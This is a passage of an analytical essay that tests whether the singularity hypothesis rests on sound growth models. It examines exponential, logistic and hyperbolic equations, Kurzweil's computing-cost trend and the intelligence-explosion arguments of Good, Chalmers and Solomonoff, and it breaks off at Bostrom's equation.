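# Does the Singularity Hypothesis Rest on a Valid Exponential Model of Technological Growth?

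## What exponential, logistic and hyperbolic growth assume

The singularity hypothesis is the claim that some quantity, usually the intelligence of machines, will grow at an accelerating rate until it causes a break in human history. The idea goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann, whose colleague Stanislaw Ulam recalled in 1958 a conversation about technology speeding up towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race". In the mid-1960s the statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism. A machine that was better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could build one better than itself. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". The writer Vernor Vinge and the inventor Ray Kurzweil later popularized the word "singularity".

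*Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) splits the hypothesis into a quantity, a claim that its growth will accelerate, and a claim that the acceleration will lead to a discontinuity in history. Thorstad thinks the hypothesis is false, but the split is fair and comes from an earlier volume of essays with contributors on both sides. The claim about acceleration concerns the shape of a curve. Exponential, logistic and hyperbolic curves recur in the dispute, and each rests on a different assumption about how growth depends on the amount already there.

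### What "singularity" means

Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, lists nine meanings of "singularity" and notes that many writers use several at once. Three matter here. The first is accelerating change, in which technology, and the economy with it, grows exponentially or faster. The second is the intelligence explosion, Good's loop in which smarter systems make still smarter ones. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, define it by its speed, as AI-driven progress that fits years of advances into months or less. The third is a mathematical infinity, in which a quantity passes every finite value before some definite date.

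Hardly anyone expects growth to become infinite. Sandberg doubts that anybody finds this plausible and leaves it out of the three most common families of meaning for "singularity", the third of which is the "prediction horizon" (a point past which nobody can foresee events). Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy, Part I*, traces the metaphor to black holes rather than to mathematics. Infinity is still relevant because some growth equations produce one and others cannot. It also affects how people respond to the word "singularity". Sandberg complains that they assume a technological singularity must involve a mathematical one and then ignore the whole subject as unphysical.

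The meanings also describe developments that can occur separately. Computing power could grow exponentially for decades without any machine designing its successor. An intelligence explosion, as Chan and colleagues define it, could run for a year and then level off, with every quantity staying finite. So an argument against infinite growth does not refute the other two claims, and evidence of steady exponential growth by itself gives little support to the intelligence explosion.

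### Exponential growth

Write A for the amount of something at time t, and dA/dt for the speed at which that amount changes. The simplest growth law makes the speed proportional to the amount:

dA/dt = kA

Dividing both sides by A gives (dA/dt)/A = k. The left-hand side is the per-unit growth rate, meaning how fast the total grows for each unit already present. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) explains that for a population of animals, k is the birth rate minus the death rate.

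To find A at any given time, put everything containing A on one side, so that dA/A = k dt, and add up both sides from the start, when the amount is A0. The left side comes to ln(A/A0) and the right side to kt. Hence

A(t) = A0 e^(kt)

The amount doubles when e^(kt) equals 2, which happens after a time of (ln 2)/k, or roughly 0.69/k. This time doesn't depend on the starting amount, so going from one to two takes as long as going from a billion to two billion.

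This convenient property comes from a strong assumption. A constant k means that each unit reproduces at the same rate however many others there are, so growth in their number neither slows it down nor speeds it up. The lack of a speedup matters just as much for the singularity, since the hope (or fear) is that a larger stock of technology makes each piece of it more productive. For technology, a constant k means that each unit of existing capability yields the same amount of new capability per year in a primitive laboratory as in an advanced one.

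Thorstad distinguishes two senses of "accelerating growth". Exponential growth accelerates in absolute terms, because it adds more each year than the year before, but not in relative terms, because the percentage added each year stays the same. Growth rates are normally given in relative terms, and by that measure exponential growth is steady. It can also be slow. Thorstad calculates that at 2 percent a year, a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years. With a doubling every two years it takes twenty, although the two curves differ only in the size of k.

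Bacteria show what would happen if k stayed constant. If one cell and all its descendants divided every 20 minutes, there would be 2^144 cells after 48 hours, or about 2 × 10^43. A University of Hamburg exercise puts the mass of a cell at about 10^-12 grams and that of the Earth at 6 × 10^24 kilograms. The colony would then weigh about 2 × 10^28 kilograms, more than three thousand times as much as the Earth, having passed the Earth's mass shortly after hour 44. The University of Texas' *Exponential Population Growth* calculates that a layer of bacteria a foot deep would cover all land and oceans after 36 hours.

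The calculation is also very sensitive to k. The Hamburg exercise uses a division time of 15 minutes rather than 20. Over 48 hours, this small difference adds 48 doublings, which multiplies the final number of cells by almost 300 trillion. A modest error in a measured growth rate therefore has little effect on a prediction for the next hour but can make a two-day prediction useless.

The arithmetic is correct, and 20 minutes is a realistic division time for a well-fed cell. But that rate holds only for cells with plenty of food and room, and the calculation applied it far outside those conditions. Every model has a range of validity, which is the span of times, sizes and conditions over which someone has shown that it holds or has good reason to expect it to. The equation dA/dt = kA doesn't specify that range. It gives an answer for hour 48 just as it does for hour 2, so the limit has to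 be found from the biology.

The absurd result also does not show when the model stops working. It proves only that the model must have failed by hour 44, and a real culture runs short of food much earlier, while it still fits in a flask. The same is true of exponentials in technology. Showing that a trend would eventually need more energy than the Sun supplies establishes that it must stop at some point, but not whether it will stop next year or after another thousandfold increase.

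### Logistic growth

The logistic equation puts a brake into the law itself:

dA/dt = kA(1 − A/K)

Here K is a ceiling, for example the number of bacteria that the food in a flask can support. Dividing the equation by A gives a per-unit growth rate of k(1 − A/K) instead of k. When A is tiny compared with K, this rate is very nearly k and the curve looks exponential. The rate falls to k/2 when A is half of K, and to zero when A reaches K, where growth stops. The graph of A over time is therefore an S-curve. Ord multiplies the equation out to kA − kA²/K, where the subtracted term slows growth. This term is negligible at first but controls the long run.

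The solution is A(t) = K/(1 + (K/A0 − 1)e^(−kt)). If A starts at 1 with k = 0.1 and a ceiling K of 100, then at time 9 the logistic curve is at 2.42 and the pure exponential is at 2.46. With a ceiling of 1,000, the logistic curve is also at 2.46, to two decimals. The early part of a logistic curve therefore gives almost no information about its ceiling. Telling a ceiling of 100 from one of 1,000 at time 9 would require measuring A to within about one percent, and real measurements of technology are seldom that accurate.

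Sandberg applies the logistic equation to knowledge. If the number of useful facts is finite, each discovery leaves fewer to find, and knowledge follows an S-curve towards that limit. Some writers use "singularity" for the curve's inflexion point, halfway up, where absolute growth is fastest. Progress begins to slow after this point, so this usage is close to the opposite of what most people mean by the word.

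The logistic equation assumes that the per-unit growth rate falls linearly as A rises and that the ceiling, K, is fixed. Neither assumption follows from resources being finite. For technology, the fixed ceiling is the doubtful assumption, because inventions sometimes raise the ceiling for later inventions.

### Hyperbolic growth

Suppose now that growth depends on some other power of the amount:

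dA/dt = kA^r

The returns exponent is r, and the per-unit growth rate is kA^(r − 1). If r is 1, the rate is the constant k and growth is exponential. If r is below 1, the rate falls as A rises. With r = 1/2, A grows with the square of time, so it keeps rising forever, but each doubling takes longer than the last. If r is above 1, the rate rises with A, so each unit becomes more productive as the number of units grows.

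Take r = 2. Then dA/A² = k dt, and adding up both sides gives 1/A0 − 1/A = kt. Rearranged,

A(t) = A0/(1 − kA0t)

The denominator reaches zero when t = 1/(kA0), so this curve, a hyperbola, goes to infinity at a finite time.

The doubling times show how this is possible. With A = 1 at the start and k = 0.1, A reaches 2 at time 5, 4 at time 7.5, 8 at time 8.75 and 16 at time 9.375. Each doubling takes half as long as the previous one. The doubling times 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + ... add up to 10, so infinitely many doublings fit in before time 10. An exponential with the same k takes 6.9 units of time for every doubling.

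| Time | Logistic (ceiling 100) | Exponential | Hyperbolic (r = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.64 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 9 | 2.42 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 2.65 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 10 | 2.67 | 2.72 | infinite |
| 50 | 60 | 148 | no value |
| 100 | 99.6 | 22,026 | no value |

At time 9, the exponential is about 2.5 and the hyperbola is 10. At time 10, the exponential has risen to 2.7, while the hyperbola has no finite value.

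An exponent of 2 is an extreme case. For any r above 1, the curve reaches infinity at time 1/((r − 1)kA0^(r − 1)). *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives this formula in slightly different symbols. With the same k and the same starting value, that time is 20 for r = 1.5, 100 for r = 1.1 and 1,000 for r = 1.01. The closer r is to 1, the longer the curve resembles an exponential. At time 9, the curve with r = 1.1 is at 2.57, compared with 2.46 for the exponential and 2.42 for the logistic curve with a ceiling of 100. By time 100, the hyperbolic curve has reached infinity, the exponential has passed 22,000 and the logistic curve has levelled off just below 100. Laws that differ by only a few percent over the observed period can therefore diverge without limit later, so the choice between them has to rest on something besides the early fit.

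The literature uses the symbol r for two quantities, a ratio and the exponent on A. In Chan and colleagues, r is the returns to research effort, a ratio comparing how much extra research labour helps with how fast ideas get harder to find. In their model, as Li and colleagues restate it, the exponent on A is 1 + β(r − 1), where β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. Both quantities have their dividing line at 1. Away from 1, they agree only when β is close to 1, as it is in the central estimates, where a ratio of 1.386 corresponds to an exponent of 1.39. If β were 0.5, the same ratio would give an exponent of only 1.19.

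An exponent above 1 in technological growth is usually explained by feedback, in which each part grows faster as the total increases. Bacteria have no obvious reason to grow this way. Sandberg describes a model in which population grows logistically toward a ceiling proportional to technology, T, while technology grows at a rate proportional to population times T. If population stays close to its ceiling, it is also proportional to T, so technology grows at a rate proportional to T², which is hyperbolic. Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, gets the same exponent more directly. AI, A, grows at a rate kIA, where I is the intelligence of the engineer. If the AI then replaces the engineer, I becomes A and the rate becomes kA². These derivations show how a rising per-unit rate could arise, but not that the proportionalities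 they assume hold in the world.

The infinity does not by itself make a hyperbolic model unusable. Kendiukhov says that AI cannot reach an infinite level. Chan and colleagues, according to Li and colleagues, treat the infinity as the point where their model breaks down, and *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) reports the same interpretation among researchers who study long-run evolution. Sandberg compares it to the infinities in theories of gravity, which physicists still use away from the points where those infinities occur. In one respect a hyperbola is more informative than an exponential, because it gives a date by which it must have stopped being true, while an exponential stays finite forever. The real process may leave the hyperbola long before that date.

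Sandberg reviews work by economists who consider a law for the growth of knowledge plausible only if knowledge never becomes infinite at a finite date and never starts from zero at a finite date in the past. An exponent above 1 violates the first condition. An exponent below 1 violates the second, since running the curve backwards brings knowledge to zero (with r = 1/2 and the numbers above, at 20 units of time before the start). Only r = 1 meets both conditions, so on this argument knowledge must grow exponentially. Sandberg objects that the argument requires one equation to hold over all of time, which is too much to ask of a simplified model of a complicated process. The objection is right. A hyperbola may describe a few decades well even though it reaches infinity at a finite date, and an exponential is not more reliable for the centuries ahead merely because it avoids this.

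### Why an exponential contains no singularity

Shifting the starting point of an exponential from time zero to time s gives A(t + s) = e^(ks)A(t), which is the original curve multiplied by a constant. Because this shift only rescales the vertical axis, the curve has the same shape at every date, and the location of the "knee" where it seems to turn sharply upwards depends on the choice of axes.

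In the best-known version of the hypothesis, Kurzweil (2005) describes technology as close to the knee of its curve. He expects growth before the middle of the century to be so steep that it will look vertical, while remaining finite (*The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*). The writer Kevin Kelly objected in The Technium that the curve would have looked the same from almost any point. If Benjamin Franklin had plotted the same graph in 1800, Kelly argued, he would have found the singularity happening then.

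In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil (2006) conceded the mathematical point that an exponential "looks the same everywhere" and said that his argument does not involve infinity. He argued that the break comes when a smooth curve reaches levels that transform the world, and gave the early internet as an example. When the Arpanet grew from 10,000 nodes to 20,000, a few thousand scientists took an interest. Ten years later, the network grew from 10 million nodes to 20 million. This was the same doubling on the same curve, but its consequences were far larger.

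That position is coherent, but it defines the singularity by a threshold rather than by the shape of the curve. Kendiukhov calls a singularity "weak" if machine intelligence passes human intelligence and "strong" if it goes to infinity in finite time. Any growing curve can produce the weak kind if it keeps going long enough, and Kendiukhov notes that even linear growth can. With A = 1 at the start and k = 0.1, an exponential crosses a threshold of 1,000 at time 69. Growth with r = 1/2 crosses it at about time 612, and the logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 never reaches it.

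The forecast then needs two things that the equation does not provide. The first is the level of the threshold, with a reason to think that something breaks there. An error in this level matters less than it might seem, because on an exponential each further factor of ten adds the same delay, 23 units of time in this example. Kendiukhov, assuming a doubling every 18 months, puts that delay at just under five years. The second is evidence that k stays constant until the threshold is reached. An error about this can invalidate the forecast, as it did for the bacteria. Kurzweil also accepts this condition, allowing an exponential trend to be extended only where the technologies behind it will not saturate.

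The choice of threshold matters much less if the per-unit growth rate rises. The hyperbola with r = 2 crosses 1,000 at time 9.99 and a million at time 9.99999, so either threshold gives nearly the same date, provided the law holds that far. Showing that the rate rises is harder. Ed Felten, a computer scientist, argues in Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity* that a literal singularity needs a doubling time that shrinks to zero, and that virtually nothing in nature or society grows faster than exponentially for long. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied under the post that human history is a counterexample, since population growth rose from 0.001 percent a year to 0.01, then 0.1, then 1. His figures are evidence against the claim that per-unit rates never rise. They do not show that a literal singularity will occur, because a rate can rise without limit without the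 curve ever reaching infinity at a finite date. Christiano himself expects the rise to end.

Steady exponential growth can lead to the break in history that the hypothesis predicts only if there is a threshold and growth continues until the curve crosses it. Without a threshold, the per-unit growth rate has to rise.

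## The argument from long-running technology trends

Kurzweil's version of the hypothesis has both a threshold and a rising growth rate. The threshold is the computing capacity of one human brain, and later of all human brains together. The rising rate comes from his "law of accelerating returns", the claim that technology improves at least exponentially because people use each generation of technology to build the next. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) sets out the law with equations and a fitted curve. Kurzweil based his 2005 book on the law and restated it with newer data in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024).

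### From computing power to 2045

Put together from these texts, the argument runs as follows:

1. The amount of computation that a fixed sum of money buys has grown at least exponentially since the 1890s, through five technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits.
2. Feedback explains this growth. Engineers design new computers with the help of existing ones, and better value for money attracts more investment.
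3. Each technology reaches its limits in the end, but another then takes over, so the growth will outlast the integrated circuit.
4. A thousand dollars will therefore buy the raw computing capacity of one human brain around 2023, and of all human brains around 2049.
5. Brain scanning is improving exponentially too and will reveal how the brain works. Effective software models of human intelligence will exist by the mid-2020s.
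6. With the hardware and the software both available, a machine will pass the Turing test by 2029, meaning that nobody will be able to tell its side of a text conversation from a person's.
7. Such a machine will also have a computer's speed, memory and ability to copy what it has learned. People will merge with this technology, which will multiply their intelligence many millions of times by 2045. That is the singularity.

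The evidence for the first premise is a plot of 49 well-known machines, beginning with the calculators of the 1890 US census. Kurzweil calculates that computing speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year around 2000. Moore's law, the observation by Intel's Gordon Moore that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every 24 months, is a weaker foundation because it describes only one technology. Anyone who dismisses Kurzweil's trend as a peculiarity of silicon chips has to explain the nearly seventy years of growth before them.

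Premises 5 and 6 go beyond the hardware data. Kurzweil himself calls sufficient hardware "a necessary but not sufficient condition" for human-level ability, and whether computing power turns into intelligence is a separate question. Most of what follows concerns premise 3. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes Kurzweil's argument as the most ambitious attempt to show that an AI-driven transformation is inevitable. It contrasts this argument with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's more cautious view that current trends will probably continue but might not.

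Kurzweil also applies the law far beyond computing. One chart in *The Six Epochs* takes milestones from the origin of life to the World Wide Web and plots the time to the next milestone against the time before the present. On logarithmic axes the points lie close to a straight line, and a similar line appears when he combines fifteen different lists of events. This acceleration is hyperbolic rather than exponential. Life began about four billion years ago, and the next milestone came two billion years later. The personal computer appeared roughly thirty years before the book, and the next milestone came fourteen years later. If every gap is about half of the time left until the present, infinitely many milestones fit in before the present, just as infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time on the hyperbola. Taken literally, the line implies a singularity at the time Kurzweil drew the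 chart. The physicist Theodore Modis, who condensed the lists into 28 milestones, reads the same acceleration as part of an S-curve. The computing data are a much sounder basis for the forecast.

### How S-curves can add up to an exponential

Kurzweil accepts that no single technology grows exponentially for long, and he writes that Moore's law is an S-curve. He claims that a new technology takes over as the old one approaches its limit, and that the series as a whole keeps growing exponentially.

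Suppose technology A follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 10 and reaches half of that in year 10. Technology B has a ceiling of 100 and reaches half of it in year 20, and technologies C and D continue the pattern. All four have a growth rate, k, of 0.5 per year.

| Year | A (ceiling 10) | B (ceiling 100) | C (ceiling 1,000) | D (ceiling 10,000) | Best available |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.003 | 5 |
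| 20 | 9.9 | 50 | 6.7 | 0.5 | 50 |
| 30 | 10 | 99 | 500 | 67 | 500 |
| 40 | 10 | 100 | 993 | 5,000 | 5,000 |

The best available technology improves tenfold every decade, or doubles about every three years, even though each individual technology flattens out. In year 10, technology B is still far worse than technology A. B overtakes A between years 15 and 16, when A has reached about 94 percent of its potential. Growth is uneven within each decade. The best available performance rises 1.8-fold from year 10 to year 15 and 5.4-fold from year 15 to year 20.

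A series of S-curves can therefore trace an exponential, so the objection that every technology saturates does not by itself refute Kurzweil. But the overall growth rate in the example is constant because we assumed that each ceiling is ten times the last and that each successor arrives ten years after its predecessor. If the tenfold jumps came at longer and longer intervals, overall growth would slow down. If no technology followed D, progress would stop at 10,000, and every number in the table would still be the same. The S-curves explain how exponential growth could continue through a change of technology, but they give no reason to expect the next technology to arrive on time.

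For growth to accelerate, new technologies have to replace old ones more quickly or bring larger improvements. Kurzweil says the rate of these "paradigm shifts" doubles every decade across technology as a whole, but his own dates for computing don't show this. Computing went through four technologies between 1890 and about 1958, when integrated circuits arrived, and he expected integrated circuits to last sixty years. The speed-up in his data from 1958 to 2000 happened within that one technology.

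### The equations

Kurzweil's model has two main variables. V is the power of computers, in calculations per second per unit of cost, and W is the world's knowledge of how to build them. He assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge accumulates at a speed proportional to computing power:

V = c1W

dW/dt = c2V

Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c1c2W. This is the exponential law with k equal to c1c2, so the per-unit growth rate is constant.

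To make the rate rise, Kurzweil adds N, the money spent on computation, and assumes that it grows exponentially: N = c3e^(c4t). Knowledge now grows with the total amount of computing, N times V, so that dW/dt = c1c2NW. The per-unit growth rate is c1c2N, which rises exponentially because spending does. With W0 as the starting amount, the solution is

W(t) = W0 exp[(c1c2c3/c4)(e^(c4t) − 1)]

This is a double exponential, meaning that its growth rate itself grows exponentially. It grows faster than an exponential but stays finite at every date. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to the 2005 book, derives it correctly, but the final formula in the 2001 essay is wrong. That formula raises a constant to a multiple of t and then raises the result to another multiple of t, which is equivalent to raising a constant to the power t². Such growth also accelerates, but its rate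 increases linearly rather than exponentially.

The growth rate therefore rises only because expenditure rises, and expenditure is an input to the model. If spending levels off, N becomes constant and growth returns to an ordinary exponential. The equation also makes the growth rate proportional to spending, so ten times the money should make doublings ten times as fast. Kurzweil's own figures contradict this. He describes the computer industry of the 1940s as a handful of projects and puts its 2005 revenue at more than a trillion dollars a year, but over that period the doubling time fell only from about three years to one. Most of the extra money evidently did not speed up growth, and the model has no term that would explain why. One possible explanation is that sustaining Moore's law took increasing research effort.

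The assumption that V is proportional to W matters just as much. Kurzweil calls it conservative because independent innovations multiply each other's effects. If one invention doubles the speed of a chip and another halves the work a program needs, the two together give a fourfold gain. The roboticist Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, expressed this idea as V = exp(W) and found that computing power then becomes infinite at a finite date. He thought the assumption "surely too optimistic", since new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete, but even V = W² gives a singularity. If V grows only as the square root of W, the same model gives computing power that rises in a straight line. Proportionality is therefore conservative compared with Moravec's equation, but optimistic if later discoveries add less than earlier ones, a possibility Kurzweil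 does not argue against.

Kurzweil knew that a returns exponent above 1 would lead to infinite knowledge. In the 2005 appendix, he rejected such laws because infinite knowledge is hard to imagine when matter and energy are apparently finite, and because the data to date fit a double exponential. The second reason is better, since the first would also rule out a double exponential, which passes every finite limit if it runs for long enough.

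The appendix also derives the double exponential from a network effect. If the value of a network with n members grows as n log n, knowledge (W) grows at a rate of W + W ln W and stays finite. If the value grew as n², as the engineer Bob Metcalfe proposed, the result would be a mathematical singularity, with knowledge becoming infinite in finite time. Ord shows that a much smaller change would also produce an infinity. A quantity A that grows at a rate of A log A stays finite, but raising the logarithm to any power above 1 makes it infinite in finite time. Kurzweil's conclusion that growth stays finite therefore depends on the exact form of an estimate of network value, which is a weak basis for ruling out infinity. His argument that growth will be very fast doesn't require an infinity, however.

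### How far the law is supposed to hold

Kurzweil does limit how long he expects the exponential trend to hold. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019, when transistor features would be only a few atoms wide, and he expected three-dimensional circuits to take over. Computation as a whole would keep growing until it approached the limits of what matter and energy can support. According to his models, it would not approach those limits in the twenty-first century, but they would become an issue "within a couple of centuries".

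He also answers the objection that resources run out, as they do for rabbits in a new habitat. He says technological evolution draws on the growing power of the tools themselves and the variety supplied by human ingenuity and changing markets, and that both are "relatively unbounded". This is right about knowledge, since applying it doesn't use it up. But the equations also need N, the money that pays for factories and electricity, and these are limited much as grass is for rabbits.

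The stated range is also too generous for the curve he fitted. It is

S = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

where S is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys. The formula gives 10^-5 for 1900 and about 2.5 × 10^9 for 2000. For 2100 it gives about 10^58. Kurzweil estimates the capacity of the human race at about 10^26 and expects machine intelligence at the end of the century to be "trillions of trillions" of times more powerful than human intelligence, which suggests about 10^50 for the whole world. On the fitted curve, a single $1,000 computer would exceed that by a factor of a hundred million. His own forecast for 2100 therefore requires the curve to fail before then, although he gives no date for this.

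Some of the nearer dates depend much more on the growth rate than others. The table starts from the formula's value for 2005 and compares the fitted curve with two steady exponentials. It uses the 2005 appendix's round figures of 10^16 calculations per second for one human brain and 10^26 for all human brains.

| Capacity for $1,000 | Fitted double exponential | Doubling every 12 months | Doubling every 16 months |
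|---|---|---|---|
| One human brain | 2023 | 2023 | 2028 |
| All human brains | 2049 | 2056 | 2073 |

Reaching the first milestone requires only a roughly constant growth rate, but reaching the second by mid-century requires a rising one. Kurzweil's reply to people who think he underestimates the brain also depends on a rising rate. He calculates a delay of about nine years if the brain is a thousand times more complex than he assumes, and about 24 years if it is a billion times more complex. With a steady doubling every 16 months, those delays would be 13 and 40 years.

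### Where the hardware trend stands

In 2024, Kurzweil reported that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as in 2005, after inflation, and that price-performance was doubling about every sixteen months. The two figures agree, since 11,200-fold growth over 18 years is 13.5 doublings. He describes this as "on schedule", which is fair for exponential growth, and few technology forecasts from 2005 have held up so well. But the fitted double exponential implies growth of about 220,000-fold between 2005 and 2023, roughly twenty times what he reports, and a doubling time below eleven months by the end of that period. On his figures, the doubling time rose from twelve months to sixteen, so the per-unit growth rate fell by a quarter.

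The replacement of integrated circuits is also behind schedule. Kurzweil expected them to reach their limits in the 2010s, but in the 2024 book he still places the physical limits of transistors, and their replacement, in the future. Today's AI chips are integrated circuits too. The growth since 2005 therefore provides little evidence about premise 3, because the transition it describes has not yet happened.

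In Epoch AI's *Data Insights* of 29 October 2026, Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You of the research group estimate that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. The doubling time has lengthened from under five months to nine. Epoch AI attributes the 2023 surge to demand after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, met largely by Nvidia's new H100 chip. There are signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. The total stock of AI computing power responds more slowly than sales do, and Epoch AI estimates that it still tripled in 2025.

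A 2.5-fold increase each year is faster than anything in Kurzweil's series, but his V measures computation per dollar, while chip sales also grow when customers spend more. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in data on 500 machines from 2019 to 2025, performance doubled every nine months and hardware cost doubled every year. At those rates, performance doubles four times in three years and cost doubles three times, so performance per dollar doubles only once, and most of the growth in performance comes from higher spending. Kurzweil gives the same three-year doubling time for computation per dollar from 1910 to 1950. The comparison is rough, because he tracks the best value available, and the builders of large AI systems pay for more than low-cost computation.

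Spending can't keep growing at that pace for nearly as long as computation can. The largest system in the data, xAI's Colossus, cost $7 billion and needed 300 megawatts of power in March 2025. Cost and power needs were both doubling every year. After ten more years at that rate, the largest system would cost about $7 trillion and draw 300 gigawatts.

The slowdown since 2023 does not refute the law of accelerating returns. Two or three years is a short period, and a series of S-curves should produce fast and slow spells, as the example did within each decade. By the same reasoning, the surge of 2023 does not support the law, which has to be tested against average growth over a longer period. The longest recent period available is Kurzweil's own, from 2005 to 2023. Growth stayed exponential over those 18 years, but its rate did not rise. This supports the weaker form of premise 1 and is evidence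 against the acceleration that the 2049 milestone needs.

Projections of the AI hardware trend depend more on the growth rate chosen than on whether the trend is called "exponential" or "slowing". Quarterly sales of computing power would grow a thousandfold in just under four years at the 2023 rate, but this would take seven and a half years at the present rate, provided buyers can keep raising their spending for that long.

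## The argument from machines that improve themselves

Kurzweil's forecast depends on the continuation of a curve that began in the 1890s. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good reasoned from machines that design better machines, rather than from a past trend, and concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

The argument implies that machines will keep improving, but it doesn't establish how fast. Suppose the first machine is 10 percent better than its designers, the next is 5 percent better than the first, the one after that is 2.5 percent better still, and so on. Every machine in this series designs a better one, just as Good says, yet none gets more than about 21 percent better than the original designers. An explosion needs gains that don't shrink like this and that arrive quickly.

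### The proportionality thesis

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers (2010) tries to supply the missing premise. He argues that there will be AI as intelligent as an average person, soon afterwards AI more intelligent than anyone, and soon after that AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He doesn't base this on hardware trends such as the falling price of computing, which he thinks are a poor guide because the main obstacle has been finding the right algorithms.

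The last step depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which holds that when intelligence rises, the ability to design intelligent systems rises in proportion. If each machine can design a successor 10 percent more intelligent than itself, intelligence after n generations is 1.1^n times the starting level. It passes 100 times the starting level in the 49th generation and reaches almost 14,000 times that level after 100 generations.

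This is exponential growth with generations in place of years. The argument assumes that the percentage gain per generation does not fall, though it does not extend a historical curve. Chalmers says the thesis need not hold indefinitely, and a hundred generations would be enough if a hundred such gains add up to superintelligence. This gives the argument a stated range of validity, which the calculation about bacteria lacked, but it is difficult to find evidence that the thesis holds across that range.

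Chalmers offers one example, suggesting that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person was relatively small but made the difference between a computer and nothing of importance. Thorstad objects that a single case from the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries remained, is weak evidence about a long series of improvements. The example also wrongly equates intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent without being able to design anything comparable. These objections are right, and although they don't refute the thesis, they leave it with very little support.

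The confusion between intelligence and design ability is easier to fix than the problem of diminishing returns. Chalmers shows that the argument works for any ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, as long as the abilities people care about improve with it. He calls diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle, but still thinks an explosion is more likely to fail because people, or the machines themselves, choose not to build the next generation.

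### Solomonoff's model

Forty-nine generations could take a year or a thousand years. To get from generations to dates, Chalmers combines the intelligence explosion with a "speed explosion", in which machines think faster rather than better. He quotes a version that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky published in 1996. Computing speed doubles with every two years of research, as the researchers experience time. If the researchers are machines, the first doubling takes two calendar years. They then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the next takes six months, and

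2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 4

Infinitely many doublings fit into four years, as they did on the hyperbola. Both Chalmers and Ord trace this idea to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, whose own model is more detailed. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, writes c for the size of the computer science community, counting people and machines together, and sets it to 1 at the start. The computing power that a dollar buys is x, which also starts at 1, and R is annual spending on artificial researchers. If R is 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys as much research capacity as the whole human community has. The equations are

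dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

The community grows faster when money buys more computing power, and computing power per dollar improves faster when the community is larger. Solomonoff took the doubling time with human researchers alone to be four years, so A is (ln 2)/4, or about 0.173.

The second equation is the same as dx/dt = Acx. Dividing it by the first gives dx/dc = Ac/R, so x = 1 + A(c² − 1)/(2R). Putting this back into the first equation gives

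dc/dt = R + A(c² − 1)/2

For large c the squared term dominates, so growth is hyperbolic, with a returns exponent of 2. Solomonoff calculated that c becomes infinite after 4.62 years if R is 1, 11.11 years if R is 0.1, and 21.51 years if R is 0.01, so cutting spending a hundredfold makes the time less than five times as long. An exact solution gives times about a tenth of a year shorter.

Solomonoff favoured the middle case. He estimated that ten thousand machines, each with the computing power of a human brain, would cost $100 million by about 2025, and he assumed spending of $10 million a year. He predicted at least hundredfold growth in the community over those 11 years, not infinite growth.

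Even this cautious forecast assumes that the equation holds until c reaches 100, about six weeks before it becomes infinite. By then, computing power per dollar has doubled 13 times, the last six in under a year, and the next doubling would take about two weeks. Solomonoff himself acknowledged that costs had kept falling only because new technologies replaced old ones, and that for technologies nobody had yet discovered, "we only have a faith based on performance of the past". This argument therefore also depends on Kurzweil's third premise, that another technology will take over in time.

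The other questionable assumption is that A is constant. The equation d(ln x)/dt = Ac means that a researcher of a given capacity increases computing power by the same percentage per year however advanced the technology already is. The first and thirteenth doublings each take four years of work by a community of the original size. In Yudkowsky's version, each doubling takes two years of the researchers' own time. This assumption keeps the constant rate of the exponential model but applies it to research effort rather than calendar time, and feedback then makes the growth hyperbolic.

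A small change to the series shows how much depends on this. Let each doubling need g times as much work as the last, while the researchers still become twice as fast. Each doubling then takes g/2 times as long as the one before:

- With g = 1.5, the doublings take 2, 1.5, 1.125 years and so on, and the infinity arrives after eight years instead of four.
- With g = 2, every doubling takes two years and growth is exponential.
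- With g = 3, the doublings take 2, 3, 4.5 years and so on, and growth is slower than exponential.

The speed explosion therefore still occurs if difficulty rises moderately, but not if it rises as fast as the researchers' speed. Ord points out that sustaining Moore's law has required more and more labour and capital.

### Bostrom's equation

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) puts the matter more generally:

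dI/dt = optimization power / recalcitrance

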